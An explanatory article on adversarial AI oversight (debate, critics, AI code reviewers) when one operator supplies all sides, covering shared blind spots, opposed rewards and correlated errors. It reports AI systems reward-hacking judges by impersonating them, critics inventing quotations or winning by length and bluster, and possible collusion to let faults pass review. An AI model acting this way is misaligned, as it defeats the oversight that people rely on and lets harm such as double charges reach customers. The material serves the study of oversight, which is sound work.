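# Independence of adversarial roles when one operator supplies every AI advocate

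## Adversarial oversight and who supplies the two sides

Adversarial oversight checks an AI system's work by having a second AI argue the other side or a team look for faults. It is part of scalable oversight, the wider problem of how people can supervise systems whose work they could not check on their own. Often a single organisation, the *operator*, builds, trains, instructs and pays for both sides. This is cheap and convenient, but it is unclear how much the opposition between them then improves the check.

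### Why set one AI against another

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others, such as a robot's backflip, that a person cannot do but can recognise as done well. In still harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw that is too subtle for the person to find but that they could understand once someone pointed it out. That objection may also be mistaken, so someone must be free to answer it, and someone else must be free to reply to that answer, which leads to a debate.

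"AI Safety via Debate" uses the board game Go as an illustration. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, is any good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to the move, and the two copies can play on until the game ends. The novice then only has to see which side has the higher score.

In the version Irving and colleagues proposed for general questions, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge picks the winner. One side gains exactly when the other loses, a payoff rule called *opposed rewards* below. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One side answers Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side replies that an expedited passport takes only two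 weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, and has to weigh only the line of argument each side considered its strongest, not everything that bears on a holiday. The scheme assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to show where this holds. Whether it still holds when both sides are copies of one model is a further question.

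### The roles

An *advocate* is a person or an AI assigned to argue one side or attack a claim. The *judge*, also a person or an AI, hears the advocates and decides. In a *debate*, two AI advocates argue for opposite answers. Irving and colleagues, however, let their debaters choose their answers, so both could defend the same one and neither had to lie. Later experimenters mostly assign the sides, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did.

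The same study introduced the usual comparison case, *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues to the judge unopposed. In the standard experiment, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. Since chatbot users already have roughly this arrangement, an opponent is worth adding only if it improves on consultancy.

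An opposing advocate sometimes helps judges reach the right answer, even when one model argues both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but was little changed under consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the two groups started at different levels, the change within each group is more informative than the gap between their final scores. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

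A *critic* is an AI whose task is to find faults in another AI's output, but it need not oppose everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied an arrangement in which a proposer writes an answer and argues for it, and the critic then decides whether to agree. They criticize standard consultancy as an artificially weak alternative to debate because it makes a model defend answers it would not have given. Their own version lets the model argue for the answer it produced.

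A *red team* is a group of people or AI systems whose job is to find ways a system fails or can be misused. It usually attacks a whole system, while a critic attacks a single output. It usually reports to managers without anyone formally arguing the other side.

### One company, three copies

Imagine a company that sells online subscriptions and has its own AI model. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a change to the software that retries failed payments. The change has a bug that occasionally charges a customer twice. A second copy, the critic, argues against the change. A third copy, the judge, reads the change and the critique and decides whether the change goes live. All three copies run on the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) and differ only in their instructions and the material they are given.

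Something close to this already happens at OpenAI, where the code writer and the code reviewer "are the same underlying model with different tasks" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025). They worry that the model may learn to game its own checks. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz described the danger as code that slips past the reviewer "by default". The team has no direct measure of this, so it tracks how often authors alter their code after the reviewer comments. They do so 46% of the time for changes that the AI wrote entirely, against 53% for changes that people wrote. The team takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains about as effective on the model's own work. The figures offer only weak reassurance about the faults that the reviewer misses, which matter most here, because those faults produce no comment and so aren't counted.

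Letting AI make the final decision is more recent. When Anthropic announced its AI code reviewer in March 2026, approval was still up to a person, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). By October, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and two colleagues, 2026) described a process in which Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and a second agent reads each change in a fresh context. Other agents look for bugs, and still others vote on the findings. A classifier then determines whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two people, though some parts of the code always need a person. The reason for this process is the volume of changes. In Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes going in each day rose from about 2,500 in May to more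 than 30,000 in September. PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

Most firms have not removed the human reader, as the company with three copies has. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a seller of AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still read most or all AI-written code before it is merged.

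### What the two sides can share

"Independent" can mean several things in such an arrangement, and an operator can supply some of them while lacking others.

The sides may share *knowledge*, through their weights and training data. A writer and a reviewer from one model family have the same architecture, training corpus and reward signal, and *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) infers that their errors will be correlated. If two reviewers each miss a fifth of all faults independently, both will miss only one fault in twenty-five. If they miss the same faults, a fifth still get through, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For example, if the model learned from its training data that retrying a payment is harmless, the writer will produce code that can charge a customer twice, and the reviewer will pass it. A fault that neither side can detect because both learned from the same source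 is a *shared blind spot*.

The proposer and the critic may share incentives through the reward rule. If training rewarded the model whenever a change went live, the critic has learned to favor the same outcome as the proposer. An operator can give the two opposing rewards, by rewarding the critic for each real fault it exposes, but this has to happen during training. Telling one of two identical copies to be harsh changes its instructions but not the incentives it learned in training.

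The AI advocates may share a *master*, an operator who appoints, instructs and funds them, and can replace them. This need not involve bad faith. Trębacz and colleagues chose to have OpenAI's reviewer miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many. The choice is sensible, and it shows that the operator decides how confident a critic must be before it reports a fault.

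The judge may also be related to both advocates. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of models, with one model acting as both proposer and critic and a weaker model as judge. Adding the critic helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked the critic's points for itself. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, the company that uses three copies of one model can't expect the critic to help, because its critic and judge are equally capable. The critic would need more time, better tools or more information than the judge.

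| The sides may share | Three copies of the company's model | The company's internal red team |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | All of it; only instructions and the material in view differ | Part of it: people bring their own experience, but also the company's assumptions, and its blind spots if they attack with its own model |
| Incentives | Whatever the training rewarded; opposed only if the operator trained them so | Pay comes from the company whose release a finding may delay |
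| A master | The operator writes every instruction and can swap out any copy | The company hires, assigns, funds and can dismiss the team |
| A related judge | Yes, a third copy | Usually: managers of the same company decide what to do with the findings |

The rows can vary independently. If the company rents a rival's model to act as critic, the first row changes a good deal but the third hardly at all, since the company still writes the instructions and can cancel the contract. An outside inspector who works with the company's own model changes the third row much more than the first.

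*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) instead distinguishes four ways a reviewer can be independent of the author: in context (it has not seen the conversation that produced the work), in time (it has no memory of earlier reviews), in structure (it is not the author's subordinate) and in model. The scheme is useful for the knowledge row, where it separates what a model learned in training from what it has just read. A fresh context is easy for an operator to provide but may not help much. In Song's small experiment, review in a fresh session did not score significantly better than review in the original conversation. The scheme does not cover who pays the reviewer or what the reviewer's training rewarded.

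### The public defender

In criminal courts, the state pays both the prosecutor and the public defender, who represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this arrangement in *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981). Russell Dodson had sued the county-employed lawyer who withdrew from his appeal of a robbery conviction because she considered it frivolous. The Court held that a defender doing a lawyer's ordinary work for a client does not act for the state. It reasoned that, apart from who pays, the relationship is the same as between any lawyer and client. The profession's rules forbid whoever pays the lawyer to direct the lawyer's judgment, and the state has a constitutional duty to respect the defender's independence. The Court also acknowledged that the state's decisions may determine the size of a defender's caseload and the quality of the law library. It was ruling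 on what the law requires, and it declined to assume that the county had interfered without evidence that it had.

No study found so far directly tests the comparison between state-funded defenders and AI advocates, so applying findings about one to the other is an inference. The comparison is strongest for the party that funds them. The state and the operator each fund their own opponent, and each can weaken that opponent without giving it an improper order. A critic with too little computing time is like a defender with too many cases. OpenAI's reviewer found fewer of the known bugs when it had a smaller computing budget, and its performance fell faster on code the model had written than on code people had written.

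The comparison is weaker on what keeps the advocate doing its job. A defender is bound by professional rules that the state, which pays the defender, cannot rewrite at will. The defender also has a client, who notices a poor defence and can object, as Dodson did. The operator writes the critic's rules, and the customer who pays twice takes no part in the proceedings. Some US defenders also have a board between them and the government, as the American Bar Association (2023) recommends.

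In other respects, an AI advocate differs from a lawyer. It has no career to protect, so it has no obvious reason to soften its opposition for fear of losing the next appointment, as a defender might. Training could still have the same effect if it rewarded the model for telling the operator what the operator liked to hear. An AI advocate can also be a copy of its opponent, whereas a prosecutor and a defender are two different people even if they went to the same law school. On this point the lawyers' record is probably too encouraging, because opposing lawyers differed in what they knew even when the same source paid them both.

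AI advocates are easier to test than human defenders. An operator can run the same case a thousand times in an afternoon, with a different critic or under different conditions, while nobody can rerun a trial that way with a new defender or with the same defender on half the pay. Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges. Such tests need cases with known answers. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one method, in which advocates argue about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they have read and the judge has not. Another method, which Song used, is to plant faults in advance and count how many a reviewer finds. Courts can seldom measure the result, so they have to rely largely on rules and institutions to keep a defender independent. For an AI advocate, measurement can partly replace those safeguards, provided that the model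 behaves in the test as it does on the job.

For the company with three copies, whether the customer is charged twice depends on whether the critic can see the fault in the proposer's draft, whether it will report the fault, and whether the operator can keep that report from having any effect.

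## Deciding whether opposed rewards are enough

A company that runs three copies of one model can train the two sides on opposed rewards, which changes the critic's incentives without buying a second model. The critic then raises its own score by attacking. If that is enough to make it independent, it hardly matters that one operator supplies both sides. The case for this view is good, and much of it comes from arguments in which a single party supplies both sides.

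### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed their debate game as a way to train models. In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself many times, and training shifts its weights towards whatever won. Afterwards the operator can drop the debate and use only the opening answer, since training against an opponent's attacks has already shaped it.

Suppose the company with the payment software trains its model this way. The proposer states that its change is safe. The critic earns nothing by agreeing, so it looks for the statement most likely to turn the judge against the change. It might point to the line that retries a payment without checking with the bank whether the first attempt went through. The judge then has to review only that line instead of the whole change, and over many games the proposer learns that careless retry code loses. None of this requires the critic to be independent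 of the proposer.

Irving and colleagues see an advantage in giving both players the same weights, because a much stronger player could tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. They also suggest letting each player read the other's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes before its output. This would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though perhaps not easy to refute.

The theoretical support for opposed rewards comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs. Let *H* stand for a judge who can only make quick checks. Alone, the judge can answer a question *q* only if *H(q)* settles it. With one helper, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is some evidence *x* such that *H(q, x)* holds". Adding an opponent makes the test stricter, because there must be an *x* such that *H(q, x, y)* holds for every reply *y*. More rounds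 add more of these clauses. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question and both sides play perfectly, a quick judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose the proposer states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for one of the halves must be false too, and the critic says which. They repeat this with the disputed half until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The proof assumes that both players play perfectly, but it doesn't depend on who owns them.

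Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Both players used the same search procedure, so they differed only in what they were trying to prove. But neither could lie about a pixel, which made the judge's work much easier than it would be with arguments in words.

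The argument for opposed rewards depends on a judge who rewards truth. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and the judge may lack the concepts to follow a sound objection. Faults must also be demonstrable. Two players cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody can reveal the coin. Similarly, each step of a dishonest forecast may be plausible, even though the chance events were picked so that the overall outcome is very unlikely. The critic must also notice the fault, and opposed rewards give a copy a motive to attack without giving it any knowledge its opponent lacks.

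The players must also have nothing to gain from colluding. When one side's gain is the other's loss, two copies cannot both benefit from trading favours, such as taking turns to let each other's lies pass. Irving and colleagues point out that repeating the game does not change this. They considered rewarding both players when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on lies that sound consistent. Opposed rewards would also stop preventing collusion if a player found a way to tamper with the software so that both sides win.

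Even if all this holds, training may fail to find the good strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first copy that starts lying again.

### One employer, two partisans

In *Advocates*, the economists Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued that an employer can motivate the search for evidence more easily by hiring partisans than by hiring one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model, in which a decision maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. Finding evidence for either option takes effort, and if evidence for both turns up, it cancels out and the decision maker keeps the status quo. The employer cannot write a contract about effort or the quality of evidence, so pay can depend only on the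 final decision.

Suppose each search succeeds half the time and a neutral investigator earns a bonus whenever the decision departs from the status quo. If she searches on one side only, she earns the bonus half the time. If she searches on both sides, she earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which also happens half the time. The second search takes effort and adds nothing to her pay, however large the bonus. Paying her for the status quo does not help either, because evidence that cancels out leads to the same decision as no evidence.

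Using two advocates removes the difficulty. If a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, the advocate for A wins when his search succeeds and his rival's fails, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). A prize of *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)] therefore gives him an expected payment equal to the cost of his search. When *x* is one half, the prize is four times that cost.

In this model, one employer hires both advocates, writes both contracts and pays both prizes. Beniers and colleagues give the example of European budgets, where the spending ministries argue for more money and the finance ministry for less, within one government. The model gives direct theoretical support for a common operator, but the result depends on two conditions that AI oversight may not meet. The advocates in the model cannot forge or conceal evidence, while a language model can do both. The employer also wants the right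 decision, while an operator with a release date may want a particular decision.

### Two debaters with the same weights

The closest test so far is in a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). It studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model learns by trial and error from scores that another AI gives it. The usual problem is reward hacking, where the model finds what the AI judge wrongly rewards and does more of it.

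One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles. As proposer it solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and as critic it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged, and its weights stayed fixed. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and each role's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the proposer gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Rewards from both roles updated the same weights. The team also trained the same model in two other ways for comparison: before the same judge without a critic, and directly on the correct answers to find an upper limit on performance. The debate runs used the correct answers only for measurement.

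At its best, the model trained by debate solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% for the model trained without a critic and 77.3% for the ceiling. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the model trained without a critic and the ceiling. The margin is small and is based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic.

Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell. The proposer had learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge still told right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Because an operator without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training,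 this stability matters more than the two-point difference.

The critic's instructions mattered very little. Kenton and colleagues told it in one prompt to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and in another to make the strongest case against the proposer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it behaved the same under both prompts. The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers, but training removed the effect of that instruction too. For an arrangement with one operator, this is partly reassuring because a critic that training rewards for attacking may still attack when its prompt urges restraint, but the instruction to be fair also had no lasting effect.

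Opposed rewards also led the critic to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, stopped this. At 150 words the critic still used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless the designer restricts the players. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

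When the team weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning, the critic began to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply repaired much of the damage and brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved without a reply. In a separate test, the team used the correct answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic learned this slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so it could know the truth and still fail to convince the judge.

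Kenton and colleagues compare their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training. The proposer's accuracy also rose in their study, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training.

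So a proposer can improve while the verdicts get worse. That may be tolerable for an operator that uses debate only to train the proposer and then discards the critic. But the company with three copies needs accurate verdicts, because its judge decides which changes go live. If the critic has learned to win by bluffing, the judge will block sound changes, and the managers will soon ignore the critic.

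It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from training the critic and proposer against each other or whether any critic would provide it. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the proposer did no better than no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, got a different result on ten programming problems. They imitated training by sampling up to 20 attempts and keeping the one that scored best. Adding a critic stopped the proposer from overfitting to the judge, and optimising the critic as well brought no significant further gain. Ten problems is a small sample, and picking the best of 20 attempts is much weaker than training.

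Neither experiment compares a critic that shares the proposer's weights with an equally well-trained critic from another supplier. Kenton and colleagues showed that a debate between two models with the same weights can be useful. It is still unknown how much better a debate between models from different suppliers would be. The difference probably depends on how many faults both copies of the same model miss.

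### When rivalry does the damage

Some researchers think that the contest itself is the problem. In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of models to find errors in answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. In one version the models tried to win the debate, and in the other their prompts told them to criticise each other supportively and fill in what the other had missed. The researchers measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that are reported. On GPT-4's answers, GPT-4o mini scored 74.9 alone, 61.1 when it competed against Llama 3.1 with GPT-4o mini also acting as judge, and 76.3 when the two models collaborated.

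In the transcripts, debaters misread the task to suit their case, overstated their confidence and steered the argument towards side issues, which Chen and colleagues call debate hacking. But the judge made a large difference. When Llama 3.1 judged the same pair, competition scored 73.4, slightly below the 74.8 that Llama 3.1 scored alone. The competitive format also assigned the debaters opposite positions, so one always had to defend a falsehood, a requirement the original proposal deliberately avoids. The collaborative prompts asked each debater to look for weaknesses in its own claims and to state its confidence, so some of the gain may come from those requests.

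Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, based a format on human mediation. Two models look for the crux of their disagreement, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. On 620 expert-level questions where exactly one model was right at first, weak judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this format and 49.2% with debate, which is about what they would get by choosing between the two answers at random. The collaborative format did better than debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

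But the judge contributed little to the better figure. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. When both models settled on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never caught it. Following the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. With stronger judges the ranking reversed, and debate led by about three points.

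Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest, but adversarial oversight is meant for cases where that assumption is unsafe. Their models also came from different companies, and their method begins only where the two disagree. Two copies of one model will disagree less often, and if they share a blind spot about retried payments, they will agree from the start that the change is safe. Cooperation therefore looks most useful when the operator has two different models it has reason to trust, and least useful when a company has three copies of one model.

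*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a deeper theoretical objection. Earlier theory assumes that the debaters already know which arguments the judge will accept, but in practice they have to learn this from verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues construct a problem in which rival debaters, each playing a strategy that is optimal for itself, can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. This proves that rivals can learn more slowly than cooperating debaters, but it doesn't show how often real tasks have that structure.

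Lechner and colleagues' analysis of the critic's reward is more useful in practice. Suppose a critic loses a point whenever the proposer wins. In the worst case, the proposer is right and argues perfectly every time, so the critic loses every round whatever it does. Judged by this worst case, a critic that never objects is as good as any other. The researchers fix this by counting a loss against the critic only in rounds it could have won. An operator seldom knows which rounds those were unless it planted the fault itself.

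They also found that a judge's errors can multiply the debaters' mistakes. If debaters must make at least *d* mistakes to learn a task from a perfect judge, then *k* false verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. The result also applies to cooperating debaters, so an operator with an unreliable judge does not avoid the problem by switching from opposed to shared rewards.

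### What to check in the reward rule

Whoever designs a debate makes many choices that can favor one side. In the DeepMind experiment, the team chose the word limit, the penalty for breaking it, what the judge should count as correct and who spoke last. They had good reasons, and they needed several attempts to balance the game. But an operator that can adjust a game until neither side dominates can also adjust it until the critic seldom wins. A 50-word limit, for example, may be enough to explain an arithmetic slip but far too short to explain a double charge that occurs only when two systems time out together. Someone assessing the arrangement should therefore ask for the reward rule as the software computes it, not just a description of it, and for a record of every change to the rule, with the judge's accuracy before and after on problems with known answers.

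The rule must also cover draws. For the payment software, a draw might mean that the change waits for a human reviewer. If a draw gives each side half a point, the total stays at one and the two sides gain nothing jointly by agreeing to a draw. If it gives each side 0.8, two evenly matched sides both do better by agreeing to a draw than by competing, and every change goes to the human reviewer. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary runs, which did no better than training without a critic.

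Refusing to reward draws can also be a mistake, as Beniers and colleagues show. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can at most restore the status quo. If doing so is never rewarded, the second advocate stops looking, but if it is always rewarded, an advocate can collect the reward without doing any work. Their solution is to let one side search first and then set the other side's reward according to what the first side found. A critic that responds to a finished proposal already moves second, so the operator could reward it for getting a well-supported change held for human review, but not for holding back an unsupported change that would have waited anyway.

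The operator's wider aims are the hardest part to check, because they may enter through training unrelated to the debate, while the debate rule still looks perfectly opposed on paper. Suppose the judge accepts a change with probability *r*, so that the critic earns 1 − *r* on average. Suppose also that other training has given the same weights a bonus *b* whenever a change ships, and that changes ship when the judge accepts them. The critic's total becomes 1 − *r* + *br*, or 1 − (1 − *b*)*r*. A bonus of 0.5 halves what the critic gains from a rejection, a bonus of 1 removes the gain, and a larger bonus makes the critic better off when the faulty change ships.

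Real training will be messier than this calculation, and no experiment described here measured such a leak. The DeepMind team rewarded its debaters only for the verdict and for keeping to the required format and length, whereas a commercial model may also have learned from customer ratings, completed tasks or accepted code. An assessor needs to know everything that was rewarded when the shared weights were trained, both before and after the debate stage. If the critic has learned to favour shipping, telling it to be ruthless is unlikely to help for long, because the critic's instructions mattered little in the DeepMind experiment once training rewarded something else.

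## Measuring the errors the two sides share

Suppose the company with the payment software correctly rewards the critic for every real fault it exposes and for nothing else. The critic will search hard, but it will find nothing if the model learned from its training data that retrying a payment is harmless. The transcript will then look the same as if the change were sound. Further training may not help, because a reward can only reinforce objections that the critic raises at least occasionally. To measure this problem, the operator has to count the faults that both sides miss.

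### The arithmetic of shared misses

When two critics each miss a fifth of all faults, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 4% to 20%, depending on how far their misses overlap. To work it out, let *p* be the share of faults that each critic misses. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be their error correlation, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The share that both miss is

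*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both critics miss a fault is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Out of every 100 faults, the first critic misses 20, and the second catches 8 of those instead of the 16 an independent critic would catch.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for critics that miss different shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

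*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

A second critic that differs more from the first but is also weaker may therefore not help the operator. If the company replaces its second critic with one that misses 40% of faults, and whose misses have a correlation of only 0.2 with the first critic's, about 12% of faults still get past both.

With more than two critics, a common summary is the effective number. Averaging the votes of *n* equally good critics reduces random error, but less so when their errors are correlated. The average is only as reliable as that of

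*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent critics. Ten critics at a correlation of 0.4 are worth 10/4.6, or about 2.2. However many the operator adds, the number never passes 1/ρ, which here is 2.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a very similar case. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. People disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the "errors" are differences of opinion, but Kohli also found the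 equivalent of about two independent judges on a different task.

The effective number describes an average of votes, but a sound objection from one critic may be enough to stop a bad change. In that case, the important measure is how often every critic misses the same fault, which the correlations between pairs do not determine. Suppose three critics each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, so that both critics in each pair miss the same 12% of faults. All three miss 12% if those faults are the same for every pair, but only 4% if the pairs' shared misses overlap as little as possible.

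Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and shows that real models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on the same 2.3% of the problems, but they did so on 5.2%. That is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, an operator that wants to know how many errors get past all its critics should count them directly.

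### What the other side has to know

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, works out how much a debate can add when the debaters' knowledge overlaps. The result is exact, but for an idealised case. Picture what the judge rewards as an arrow of length one in a space with many dimensions. Each model can represent only some of the directions in that space. Let *K* be the length of the arrow's shadow on the better model's directions, which is the best score that model can reach alone. Let η (eta) be the length of the shadow on the directions that only the other model has. The two shadows are at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the pair can reach √(*K*² + η²) together, and the gain from debate is

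√(*K*² + η²) − *K*.

When *K* is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the gain is √0.65 − 0.8, or about 0.006. When η is 0.6, the pair covers everything the judge rewards, and the gain is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. Six times as much private knowledge produces more than thirty times the gain, because the gain grows with the square of η while η is small. In this model, a critic adds very little if it knows only slightly more than the proposer, or slightly different things.

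If the two debaters have exactly the same directions, as two copies with the same weights do, η and the gain are both zero. Young takes models trained on the same data to have the same directions. In that case, a debate between them can score no higher than a single model trained on AI feedback.

Young also shows that rivalry can destroy the gain when the best answer needs a piece from each side. In the example, each debater either contributes what it knows or plays for position. Suppose the joint answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.8 if neither does and 0.3 if only one does. Each debater receives that score, plus a bonus if it plays for position. The debater that moves first knows that if it plays for position, the second will too, so it compares 1 with 0.8 plus the bonus. If the bonus exceeds 0.2, both play for position and the score drops to 0.8. At any bonus below 0.7, the second debater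 would have contributed if the first had.

This proves that such games exist, but not that they are common. The debaters in the example are also both rewarded for the quality of their joint answer, whereas debaters with strictly opposed rewards have no shared interest. For the payment software, the result matters mainly when neither side can see the whole fault, for instance when one knows how the bank's system times out and the other knows how the company's database times out.

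The formula depends on strong assumptions. The score must be linear, which rules out thresholds such as "one double charge makes the change unacceptable". The judge must score perfectly, both debaters must play optimally, and a single common space must be able to represent both models' knowledge. Young calls the result a ceiling on what debate can add.

This is compatible with the DeepMind experiment, in which debate training improved a model that played both sides. The theorem compares the best possible results of debate and of training a single model, and actual training can fall short of both. In that experiment, training without a critic went wrong because the proposer learned to fool an imperfect judge, and the critic made this harder. A critic with the same weights can thus bring a model closer to what its knowledge allows, but not beyond it if Young's assumptions are roughly right.

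A copy can also help because models do not always apply what they have learned. In the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems on their own but correctly judged 76–91% of the proposed answers they checked. This comparison overstates the advantage of checking, since a guess between two verdicts is often right. Still, it suggests that some faults in a model's work are slips that a second copy can catch. A second copy is less likely to catch a fault that comes from a gap in the training data, because it has the same gap.

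### How alike current models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks. On another with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These results measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ.

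When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on the larger one. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An operator that chooses a critic by company name may therefore get a model very similar to the one it already has.

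*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more refined measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so CAPA corrects for the agreement their accuracy alone would produce. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice. By this measure, models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable.

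Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. One way this can happen, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In the company with three copies, the judge is therefore likely to find the proposer's error plausible even if it has no loyalty to the proposer.

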